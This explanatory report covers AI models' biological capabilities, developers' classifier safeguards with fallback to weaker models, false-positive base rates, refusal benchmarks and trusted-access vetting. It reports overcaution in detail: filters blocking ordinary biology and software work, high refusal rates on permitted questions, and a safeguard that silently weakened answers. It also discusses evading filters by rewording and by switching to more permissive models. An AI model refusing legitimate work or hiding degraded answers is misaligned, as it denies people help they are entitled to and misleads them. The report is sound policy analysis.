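Using reasoning alone, Mythos-class models separated the working shells from the failures better than a protein language model, a biological design tool trained on protein sequences. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it had not explicitly trained its models for this task. It sees the result as promising for gene therapy but also as a risk, because the same ability could help someone design dangerous viruses.

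The comparison was less demanding because the specialised model was in its basic form, whereas an expert would usually adapt such a tool to the job. Assembly is also the simplest trait of this kind to predict, and there were no human scores to compare with. Every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onwards beat the specialised model, so the ability predates the Mythos class. Anthropic describes the test as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient" for judging whether a model can predict the properties of new viral shells.

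Another part of the test may be more informative about Mythos 5. The researchers gave the models extra data from a related but different version of the virus, which could easily mislead them. The earlier Claude models did worse with this data than with reasoning alone, while Mythos 5 stayed accurate. Anthropic takes this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

Dyno also had scores from 57 people at the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who had two or three hours to predict how well different RNA sequences would perform and to design better ones. Mythos 5 predicted more accurately than 90% of them. Its designs beat those of at least three-quarters of them, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any person had. These skills matter more to a team that has a laboratory and wants to create something new than to a novice, who would struggle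 to make any virus at all.

### What developers conclude about their newest models

Anthropic assesses biological and chemical risk against two thresholds. The first is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The second is whether a model could replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

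The company says it is difficult to be fully confident whether its strongest models have crossed the threshold for known weapons, so it treats them as if they had. OpenAI was similarly cautious in December 2025, when it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The companies could not rule out that a novice could complete a weapon with AI, but neither statement means that a trial has shown this.

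Anthropic's view of how much its models could help develop new weapons changed considerably in 2026. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

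In September Anthropic found only modest gains in Mythos 5.1 and again placed it below the threshold. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. Its plans were over-optimistic and didn't account for how errors build up over a long project. These weaknesses offer little long-term reassurance, because developers are working to fix them for the benefit of ordinary scientists.

The judgement also depends on a few people's opinions. MCNAIR's independent *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human labour. Such tests are closer to real work than a quiz, but they are hard to repeat, and the experts can disagree sharply. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero.

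Most of these tests measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, but the public normally uses a version with safeguards in place. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version of the OpenAI model without safeguards set a new high score on one hazardous design task, while the version intended for release refused the task outright. A high capability score is a reason to have good safeguards, but it doesn't estimate how much help an attacker would get from the released model.

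### Trained teams and state programmes

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about the lone amateur imagined in many discussions of AI and biological weapons. A virologist with a grievance already knows how to work in a laboratory and can spot many of a model's mistakes, so modest help might fill the remaining gaps. There are far fewer such people than novices, but each starts much closer to success.

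The limited evidence suggests that trained people, who already start with an advantage, also get more help from the models. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while other users carried them forward. The biologists in OpenAI's 2024 study gained more than the students did, though the difference may be due to chance.

The clearest sign that AI can replace specialist knowledge comes from a defensive exercise. For the Mythos 5 assessment, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Only three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outperformed all three pairs with one. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40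 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five pairs, and this time the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell which plans the specialists had written. Both exercises point to a narrower gap between specialists and other biologists, but there were too few pairs for the exact order to mean much. Every pair had access to the model, so the exercises did not measure uplift directly, and nobody tested the plans in a field or a laboratory.

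In a trial closer to misuse, five teams of three drew up catastrophic biological scenarios with help from Mythos 5. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The model made the teams faster and better informed, and they reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of the work. But reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one, so none would clearly have worked.

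No published laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's seems to have tested trained biologists. This is a serious gap because trials with novices could still show little effect after AI had begun to make a real difference to professionals. A trial with experienced biologists would be difficult to run, because they are expensive to recruit for weeks and a realistic task would itself be hazardous.

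Evidence on state programmes is even scarcer. Much of what governments know about weapons programmes is secret, so companies have little information for judging how useful a model would be to such a programme. A government can hire specialists, build laboratories and spend years on a problem, so the basic help that matters to a novice would add little. A model might still speed up its work or provide expertise that it lacks. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5 without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model's file, but doesn't currently believe that such states are making this a priority.

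### The sceptics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, is a careful statement of the sceptical view. They reviewed the evidence on whether language models can provide information and help with planning, and whether biological design tools can help create something new. They found much of it speculative, methodologically immature or hard to check, and concluded that the AI of the time did not pose an immediate risk. They did not claim that future models would be harmless, and they called for more rigorous experiments.

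Researchers have since run some of those experiments. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the control group could use the whole internet and still did far worse than the group with AI. For work on a computer, this counts strongly against the objection, common in 2024, that a chatbot could offer an attacker little that a search engine could not. Agents that can operate design tools have also reduced the expertise this work requires.

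The doubt that good advice on a screen leads to success in a laboratory has held up much better. Active Site's trial is the most rigorous test of it so far, and the result was closer to what the sceptics expected than to what the forecasters did. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did. The main reply to the sceptics is that the models have improved since, which is a good reason to repeat the trial but doesn't show that the result would be different.

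Peppin and colleagues' complaint about transparency still applies to much of the company evidence. Developers have reason not to publish the plans their test participants write, but outsiders then have to trust the grading. The companies also choose the tests and decide what the results mean for products they want to sell.

A broader sceptical argument is that many people already seem to have the skill to carry out a biological attack, but almost none of them want to. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history.

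Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws a more worrying conclusion from similar facts. If attacks are rare because people who want to kill on a large scale seldom have the training, an AI system that supplies the training removes that protection. His argument holds only if lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, and Batalis thinks there have been too few attacks to tell whether it is. Would-be attackers may instead fail because they lack materials, money or patience, in which case better advice would add less risk than one would expect from the test scores.

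## Deciding which requests to block

If a developer can't rule out that its newest model would seriously help someone cause biological harm, it can keep the model private or release it to everyone while withholding dangerous biological knowledge. The second option takes more work because the developer needs a rule for which requests to block, a way to apply that rule to every conversation in real time, and something to offer the people whose requests it blocks.

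### Where to draw the line

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) divide biology into three bands rather than simply into safe and dangerous. Most of them work at SecureBio, which also helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test.

The narrowest band covers knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain the most dangerous pathogens or get past biosecurity checks. Marshall and colleagues want developers to remove this material from training data and have their models refuse to provide it to anyone except a few specially vetted people who test whether the removal worked. The middle band covers dual-use research with notable potential for misuse, including many detailed laboratory methods in virology. Verified scientists should be able to get this with oversight from their institutions. The widest band covers general or commonly known information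 about risky subjects, such as answers to a history student's broad questions about biological weapons. Models should never refuse to give anyone this information.

Without the middle band, a developer would have to choose between denying vaccine researchers their working methods and giving those methods to anyone who asks. But the middle band's boundaries are also the hardest to draw, because a substance's danger and its medical value can come from the same property. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that kept people from studying how the toxin works would also have hindered the drug's development. Live vaccine makers have a similar problem, since they have to grow the pathogen they want to protect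 against.

A rule based on subject would restrict all of this work, and one based on purpose is hard to apply because, as Anthropic points out, sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Most filters therefore rely on subject and level of detail, which they can detect from the text.

BioTIER also tests which questions existing models refuse to answer. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions, and a question was included only if the reviewers agreed on it after three rounds. The narrowest band has 249 questions, the middle one 149 and the widest 144. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a question near a boundary to a band still depends partly on judgement.

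### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The two share an underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Fable's safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic lifts some of them in Mythos for approved users. Fable has been publicly available since its release, apart from a short withdrawal that June under a US government order.

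According to its system card, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on subjects where the safeguards don't trigger, and about as well as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, where they do. In practice, Anthropic gives the public a strong model and a weaker one, with an automatic switch between them.

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. It said it blocked far more with Fable because it was worried about well-resourced attackers who might use the model for highly risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific tasks, such as predicting whether an altered viral shell will assemble. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help such attackers. A narrow filter may be enough against a novice who asks directly for a weapon, but a trained team would ask for help with separate pieces of research,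 each of which might look normal. A filter meant to deny them help therefore has to cover a lot of normal-looking research.

### From written rules to a blocked request

The process starts with a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution. It describes which content the classifier should flag and which it should let through. It needs to describe harmless uses in as much detail as harmful ones, because a classifier given only descriptions of harmful uses will tend to flag anything that resembles them.

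Anthropic then produces training data based on the rules and trains the classifier on it. The classifier checks for requests in the restricted areas, harmful answers and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic can retrain it within weeks without changing Fable.

No classifier perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic adds a safety margin. The classifier blocks requests inside this margin, even though some are very likely harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wide margin is a quick way to make an imprecise classifier safer, but it also blocks more harmless questions near the boundary.

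When the classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers it. At launch this was Opus 4.8, and by August Opus 5 had replaced it for biology. Anthropic prefers this to a refusal because Opus is still highly capable, so someone with a harmless question will usually get a useful answer.

The last step is to tell the user. Anthropic promised at launch that it would do so whenever a request about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity fell back to Opus. The notice matters because a weaker answer can sound as confident as a stronger one. A doctor who doesn't know that the model has changed may trust the answer too much, and a scientist may conclude that the best available system can't solve a problem when the problem never reached that system. The notice also helps attackers learn which wording set off the filter. This is a real drawback, but it falls on the developer rather than the user, and the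 developer can watch for people who keep rewording a blocked request.

Anthropic did not apply this principle everywhere. Fable 5 also had a safeguard against using it to develop rival language models, and users could not see when it took effect. After researchers and developers objected, the company made it visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). The spokesperson apologized and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. This safeguard did not concern biology, but the episode shows that a company can weaken a model's answers without users knowing, and that only its own policy or outside pressure may stop it.

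### False positives from launch to version 5.2

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all users and all restricted subjects, and most people don't use Claude for biology. The rate for biologists must have been far higher, because the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries.

In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch. By Anthropic's account, the alternative was to hold Fable back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, which would also have delayed access for everyone outside biology. If a company releases a model with an unfinished filter, the filter should block too much rather than too little, because wrongly blocking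 a homework question is easier to put right than giving a dangerous answer. This argument depends on the company going back to narrow the filter once the model is earning money.

Fable's classifier flagged some requests that were not about biology in the ordinary sense. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes trying to use Fable on its first day to rewrite salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from sequencing data, in another programming language. This was software engineering, and Patro had done similar conversions with Opus models. Fable immediately flagged the request and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. Genetics software is full of biological vocabulary, so a classifier with a wide margin can easily mistake work on it for biological research.

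In August Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then made new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still caught harmful and dual-use requests. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and Fable can give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks.

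If the mix of requests stayed the same, Fable now answers about 85 of every 100 biology requests that it used to hand over. So most of what the first filter caught did not need catching, even by Anthropic's own later standard. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the 85% more narrowly, to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, the change would have been a big improvement for patients and pupils but might hardly have helped working biologists.

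Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use still go to the fallback model, Opus, including those in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Retraining the classifier helps a pupil whose question was misclassified, but it won't help a virologist whose question falls under the rules, because the classifier is working as intended in sending it to Opus.

Anthropic's false positive figures include only requests that the classifier flags even though its rules don't cover them. A vaccine researcher's harmless question about a virus falls within those rules, so blocking it doesn't count as an error. Measuring how much the safeguards hinder science requires counting these requests too, but Anthropic has not published how many there are.

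Version 5.1, released in September, kept the same biological safeguards. Anthropic published one comparison that gives a rough idea of how much Fable's safeguards as a whole reduce its performance on other work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Both use the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that handing tasks to Opus probably lowers Fable's scores. Some of the gap may be due to chance, and the cybersecurity safeguards probably account for more of it than the biological ones.

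In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described a single model in two versions. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a recently expanded verification programme.

Filters don't always get more precise over time. When Anthropic brought Fable back after the June withdrawal, it added a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. In biology, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) calls the safeguards on Opus models erratic. In one week, an Opus model refused to explain a basic term in sequence analysis but freely discussed the genetics of disease-causing viruses. In September, Opus 5.5 refused to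 research why a method of preparing patients' samples works. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four leading open-weight models, some of them better than Opus 5 in the judgement of the molecular biologist who had written the question. One question with one judge is weak evidence about which model is best, but better evidence of the problem filters can cause for scientists, who can't plan a project around a tool that may stop answering after an update.

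### Why nearly all flags are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless requests if malicious ones are rare enough. As a made-up example, suppose people ask a model 100 million biology questions, 100 of which are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious questions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 99 malicious questions and about 1 million harmless ones.

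Suppose 100 out of 100 million questions are malicious, and a filter classifies 99% of both malicious and harmless questions correctly. It blocks 99 of the malicious questions, but it also blocks 1% of the harmless ones, which is about a million. Only about one in 10,000 blocked questions is malicious.

The share of flags that are right is the number of malicious requests caught divided by the number of all requests flagged. When malicious requests are this rare, almost all flagged requests are harmless. A developer that wants more of its flags to be right therefore has to lower the rate at which it flags harmless requests, because catching more of the malicious ones barely raises the share. The table shows this for the same 100 million questions.

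| Malicious questions caught | Harmless questions wrongly flagged | Malicious questions stopped | Harmless questions blocked | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | about 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | about 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 0.15% | 99 | about 150,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 99% | 0.0001% | 99 | about 100 | 1 in 2 |

The third row shows the effect of cutting wrong flags by 85%, the reduction Anthropic reported in August. This would be well worth doing because it would spare 850,000 people a blocked question, but 1,499 of every 1,500 flags would still be wrong. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only one in a million harmless questions.

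The share of flags that are correct depends on the number of malicious questions, which nobody knows. If there were 10,000 of them instead of 100, that share would rise a hundredfold to about 1%, but about 99% of the people whose requests the classifier flagged would still be innocent.

The example also understates the harm of wrong flags by assuming that they fall evenly on everyone. If each of a million people loses one answer, the damage is small. In practice, the classifier repeatedly flags the same people, because their work resembles what it is designed to detect. A filter with a low average error rate can therefore make a model nearly useless to a few thousand virologists, who are among the people society most wants to have good tools.

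### Fallback or refusal

When only one flag in 10,000 is right, a company that closed accounts or called the police after a single flag would almost always be acting against an innocent person. It also couldn't check every flag by hand, because at five minutes each, a million flags would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 people working full time for a year. The automatic response to a flag therefore has to be one that a company can reasonably apply to a million innocent people.

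Blocking can still be worthwhile at these odds. In the example, it is worthwhile if stopping one malicious request prevents more than 10,000 times the harm that blocking one harmless request causes. If each block delays a scientist by five minutes, 10,000 blocks use up about 830 hours of work, which is a small loss if it prevents even a small chance of an epidemic. Blocking is harder to justify if most malicious requests come from people who would have failed anyway, as the small number of past biological attacks suggests, or if each block delays a laboratory by a week.

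Fallback makes each wrong flag less harmful, because the user gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal. The developer can therefore use a wider safety margin. Anthropic could hardly have blocked almost all of biology at launch if every flagged question had been refused, because Fable would then have been unable to explain a blood test.

But the weaker model also answers malicious requests. For roughly every 10,000 harmless people who get a useful answer from it, one malicious person may get one too. Fallback is better than refusal only if the weaker model is much more useful to harmless users than to attackers. This is probably true in medicine and schoolwork, where the weaker model can already answer most questions. It is less clear in difficult research, where scientists and attackers both want abilities that only the stronger model has, and protecting the public means giving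 scientists worse answers.

The weaker model also needs its own safeguards, because Opus may still need to refuse a request that Fable hands over. Anthropic treats Opus 5, like Mythos 5, as having crossed its threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons. Axios reported at launch that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable passed to it, but it seems too optimistic to assume this in general. In the BioTIER test, Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of the questions in the two restricted bands.

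A biology question to Fable can therefore end in three ways: Fable answers it, the classifier passes it to Opus and Opus answers, or the classifier passes it to Opus and Opus refuses. This matches BioTIER's bands fairly well in principle, with ordinary biology going to the best model, dual-use research going to a weaker one, and the most dangerous questions being refused. In practice, the boundaries differ. Marshall and colleagues want verified scientists to get full answers in the middle band, which a weaker model can't always give, and they would let anyone ask general questions about virology.

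Fallback may become harder to use as models improve. A developer will want to replace the weaker model from time to time, as Anthropic did when it moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, to keep flagged users from falling further behind unflagged ones. Each replacement is more capable and so needs stricter safeguards. This may already be happening with the Opus models, since bede.im quotes a notice from Opus 5.5 that attributes the model's stronger safeguards to its greater capability. If the fallback model also needs a wide filter, the developer has to fall back to an even weaker model or refuse the request.

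### How OpenAI's and Google's models compare

BioTIER can help compare companies, although it measures refusals and not fallbacks. Marshall and colleagues put its questions to 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026, repeating each question ten times. They counted a response as correct if the model refused a question in the two restricted bands or answered one in the open band. They didn't test Fable, and newer models have since replaced most of those they tested.

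Anthropic's models were the strictest by a wide margin. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted questions and nearly a quarter of the questions that everyone should be able to ask, the highest rates among the 52 models on both measures. Most of the wrongly refused questions were about subjects close to the restricted ones, so the test doesn't show that Claude was refusing a quarter of ordinary biology.

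In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 67% of the restricted questions and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46%. Both answered about 98% or more of the open ones. These models were thus less likely to refuse a biologist's ordinary question, but more likely to answer a dangerous one. Anthropic's models were more likely to refuse conceptual questions, whereas recent models from OpenAI and Google mainly refused practical ones.

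A low score may reflect a company's policy rather than a failure of its filter. A developer might decide to give everyone the dual-use methods in BioTIER's middle band, and Marshall and colleagues would mark each answer containing them as a mistake. The companies' own assessments of risk don't closely match the scores. OpenAI puts GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biological and chemical capability. Google judges that Gemini 3.1 Pro is below its critical level but applies some safeguards as a precaution.

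The scores also changed within weeks. When the researchers put the same questions to four of the models again on 2 July, under the same model names, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the restricted questions, up 28 points, while GPT-5.5 had fallen 15 points to 52.3%. xAI's Grok 4.20 had fallen 12 points, and only Claude Opus 4.8 had stayed the same. An outsider can't tell from GPT-5.5's refusals alone whether OpenAI narrowed its restrictions deliberately or weakened them by accident. By the summer, a regulator who relied on a pre-release test would have had the wrong refusal rates for three of the four models.

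Google's change is the most encouraging result in the study. In May, Gemini's refusals came from the model itself. By July, almost all of them came from a filter in the service around the model, which suggests that Google had added a separate classifier. Gemini's answers to the open questions hardly changed, so at least in the middle of the range, a developer can block many more dangerous requests with little effect on harmless users. Going from 74% to 95% might affect those users more, because the remaining cases are harder and the Claude models that reached 95% also refused the most harmless questions.

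OpenAI also distinguishes between public and approved users in ways that BioTIER doesn't capture. Axios reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its most capable cybersecurity models only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies. It has opened its GPT-Rosalind science model only to selected partners. OpenAI and Anthropic thus both offer a restricted model to the public and a less restricted one to approved users, though their public models block different requests.

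These differences limit what any one company can achieve. Only 10 of the 398 restricted questions were consistently refused by every model. The most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379. In the July test, about 60% of the questions were answered by at least one of the four models, and Opus 4.8 answered none that another model didn't also answer. Someone whom Claude refuses can ask another model, which takes no technical skill. But Marshall and colleagues did not grade the answers, so some may have been wrong or useless. A strict filter on the most capable model still withholds the help that only that model can give, until a more permissive model catches up.

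Common standards would reduce this kind of shopping around, which is one purpose of BioTIER, but companies that all worked from one list would all miss whatever its writers had left out. Most of the 52 models already share a gap, since they answered every question on one subject within the narrowest band, which the researchers keep anonymous for safety. For each of the four strictest models, that subject made up more than 40% of the restricted questions that the model answered when it should have refused.

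### Determined evasion

BioTIER puts each question to a model in a single message and doesn't try to get around a refusal. A determined attacker would, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out evasion completely. It aims to make evasion slow and difficult enough that the company can detect it and step in before anyone uses it on a large scale. Most of the testing Anthropic described at Fable's launch concerned the cybersecurity safeguards, so outsiders have less evidence for judging the biological ones.

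Slowing an attacker down helps because failed attempts leave a record. A single flag is almost no evidence of an attack when 9,999 in 10,000 flags are wrong, but an account that sets off the classifier dozens of times in an evening with slightly reworded requests is much more suspicious than one that does so once. However, wrong flags aren't random, so a harmless user can also collect many of them. A virologist may set off the classifier all day while doing legitimate work, and a company can't reliably tell that virologist from an attacker by the flags alone.

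## Checking who the user is

A virologist whose questions keep triggering a filter could establish that they are legitimate by showing who they are and what they are working on. Trusted access schemes allow this, usually through the virologist's employer. These schemes give some people help that the public can't get, so the developer's choice of whom to admit matters a lot.

### From application to withdrawal

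OpenAI has published its procedure in some detail. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks the person applying for an organisation to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on its behalf. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life sciences model, *Request access* adds a check of a government identity document and asks for basic business information. These checks, which are similar to those banks do every day, establish that the applicant exists and works where they say they work.

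Reviewers then consider how the organisation is run. An applicant for GPT-Rosalind needs a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who is responsible for safety. It should give access only to people with a defined need and remove that access promptly when the need ends. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program*, for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, also considers biosafety and security controls. Much of this evidence is the applicant's own statements. A false statement breaches the contract and gives OpenAI grounds to end access, but the contract doesn't help OpenAI detect false statements.

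The applicant also has to state a purpose, and under Trusted Access for Biology Research that purpose must fit the institution's mission. A vaccine institute that wants help with vaccines should pass easily, but a marketing firm should have to explain why it needs the same help. Permitted uses range from drug development and public health to supervised teaching, but each customer may do only what its approved application describes.

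OpenAI's models give users approved for the special access programme more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but still block anything associated with weaponisation or other acute risks. BioTIER recommends a similar approach for verified scientists.

Approval also doesn't cover everyone in the organisation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a verified owner or administrator has to accept the terms and the price before anyone can use the model, and an administrator then turns it on for approved users. A university email address is not enough, because approval for one laboratory doesn't extend to others at the same university.

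The terms for Trusted Access for Biology Research set no renewal date. Customers must instead report any material change to what they said in their application, and OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time. It can also suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and the terms mention no appeal. A laboratory that builds a project around the model could therefore lose access before the project is finished.

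Scientists can also lose access through no fault of their own. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 from its approved users. It later restored the model to some US organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic developed its programme for life scientists with the US government. It had enrolled the first participants by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists*, and named the programme in September, when it released Mythos 5.1. Only certain US organisations could use the model then, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add partners in the US and abroad. By November it was taking applications for an expanded programme.

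Approved scientists get Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development in the life sciences. All other safeguards stay on, so a cancer biologist who passes the check doesn't get help breaking into computer systems. They pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as for the public Fable model.

The programme reportedly has two levels. Teams renew standard use every year, while high-risk use needs approval for each project and renewal every six months. Anthropic's announcements of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 don't confirm these terms. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels in the company's parallel scheme for computer security, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work.

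It is also unclear whether a scientist can apply as an individual. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 offered more permissive safeguards to "vetted individuals and organizations". But in November it invited organisations to apply, and the Mythos 5.2 product page says that vetted organisations currently have access.

Protein design provides some evidence of how much approval helps biologists. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in the body, so an early step in developing them is designing a molecule that attaches to it. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins for 12 targets, and two outside organisations tested the proteins in the laboratory. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. A biologist without approval has to use an Opus model for such work.

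But the Opus models may not be far behind. In a later protein-design test, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards removed, scored 82.6%. On that task, an approved biologist gains more from the lighter restrictions than from the better model. On a broader test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2, with its safeguards on, scored 74.6%. That difference is too small to mean much, so most scientists outside biology would probably gain little by applying.

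Approved users give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to monitor safety, and a drug company may not want its unpublished research stored on someone else's servers. Anthropic is introducing a system that monitors data kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, some computer-security customers can keep their existing arrangements, in which Anthropic stores none of their data, but the Mythos page mentions no such exception for life scientists.

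### OpenAI's schemes

OpenAI runs several schemes with similar names. Trusted Access for Biology Research covers its mainline models, which most customers already use. GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of models with two tiers. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense in late May 2026.

| Scheme | What it opens | Who can get it |
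|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Mainline models, for biological work | Vetted organisations with a suitable research purpose |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | An earlier specialised model, for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments | Approved organisations |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | The newest specialised model, for work at the frontier of biology | Approved organisations that pass an additional review |
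| Rosalind Biodefense | GPT-Rosalind at OpenAI's expense, with help to launch a product | Trusted developers of defences against biological threats |

An organisation needs an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI to request GPT-Rosalind. Laboratories at US universities can use the Rosalind Academic Plan instead, which includes free seats. Approved users may use the model only for internal work and can't build it into a product for outside customers. This keeps an approved company from reselling access to people nobody has checked.

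OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though the Research models are meant for more advanced biology. Presumably it relies more on reviewing Research applicants, and so less on monitoring them afterwards. Scientists doing sensitive work will welcome the lighter monitoring, but a dangerous person who passes the review will get it too, along with the stronger model.

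Rosalind Biodefense tries to give defenders a lead, while the other schemes try to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists early detection of outbreaks, epidemiological modelling and screening among the work the scheme will support. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is building software that checks DNA orders for dangerous designs, including new ones that don't resemble anything on a list.

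At the same time, OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind access to selected US government and allied partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI could help it find promising treatments and vaccines. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, also has access. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use the model to screen altered enzymes faster, partly for therapies and partly to characterise emerging biological threats. Defenders need permissive models for this last kind of work because they can't prepare for a threat without examining what makes it dangerous.

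### Managed access to biological design tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the nonprofit behind the *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, has proposed a framework for managed access to biological design tools, in which the checks match the risk of the tool. Most tools could stay open to everyone, and only users of the riskier ones would have to show who they are and why they need access.

Vetting the users of a biological design tool should be easier in one respect than vetting the users of a chatbot, because the tool does a narrow job and a reviewer can ask specific questions about its use. Someone who wants to alter viral shells for gene therapy, for example, can name the disease and the laboratory that will test the results. A general-purpose model can help with almost any project, so a user's stated purpose is much weaker evidence of what they will do with it.

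Checking users is hard for the academic groups that make many of these tools. A large AI company can hire people to review applications, but a professor with two graduate students can't, and may not want to run a server for strangers either. Such a group can instead spend an afternoon putting the model online for anyone to download. A shared service that checked each scientist once for many tools would remove most of that burden. It would also have to cover AI agents, because an approved scientist may leave an agent to operate the tool.

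### What an identity check misses

A passport and a letter from a university prove who a user is, but not what they intend to do. A user who works in science very likely has a harmless purpose, but the job doesn't guarantee it. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*).

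Insiders are a particular problem because, as trained scientists, they can do the most with good advice, and they have a plausible reason to order materials. The best-known example is from 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a veteran vaccine researcher at a US Army laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, almost any trusted access scheme would have approved the attacker.

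The more scientists a scheme approves, the more likely it is to include someone who would misuse the model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each approved scientist has a probability *p* of 1 in 100,000 of being such a person. The chance that a scheme with *n* members includes at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 1% for 1,000 members, nearly 10% for 10,000 and about 63% for 100,000. The true value of *p* is unknown and may be far smaller, but the chance still rises with membership, and a scheme that is fair to scientists everywhere will be large.

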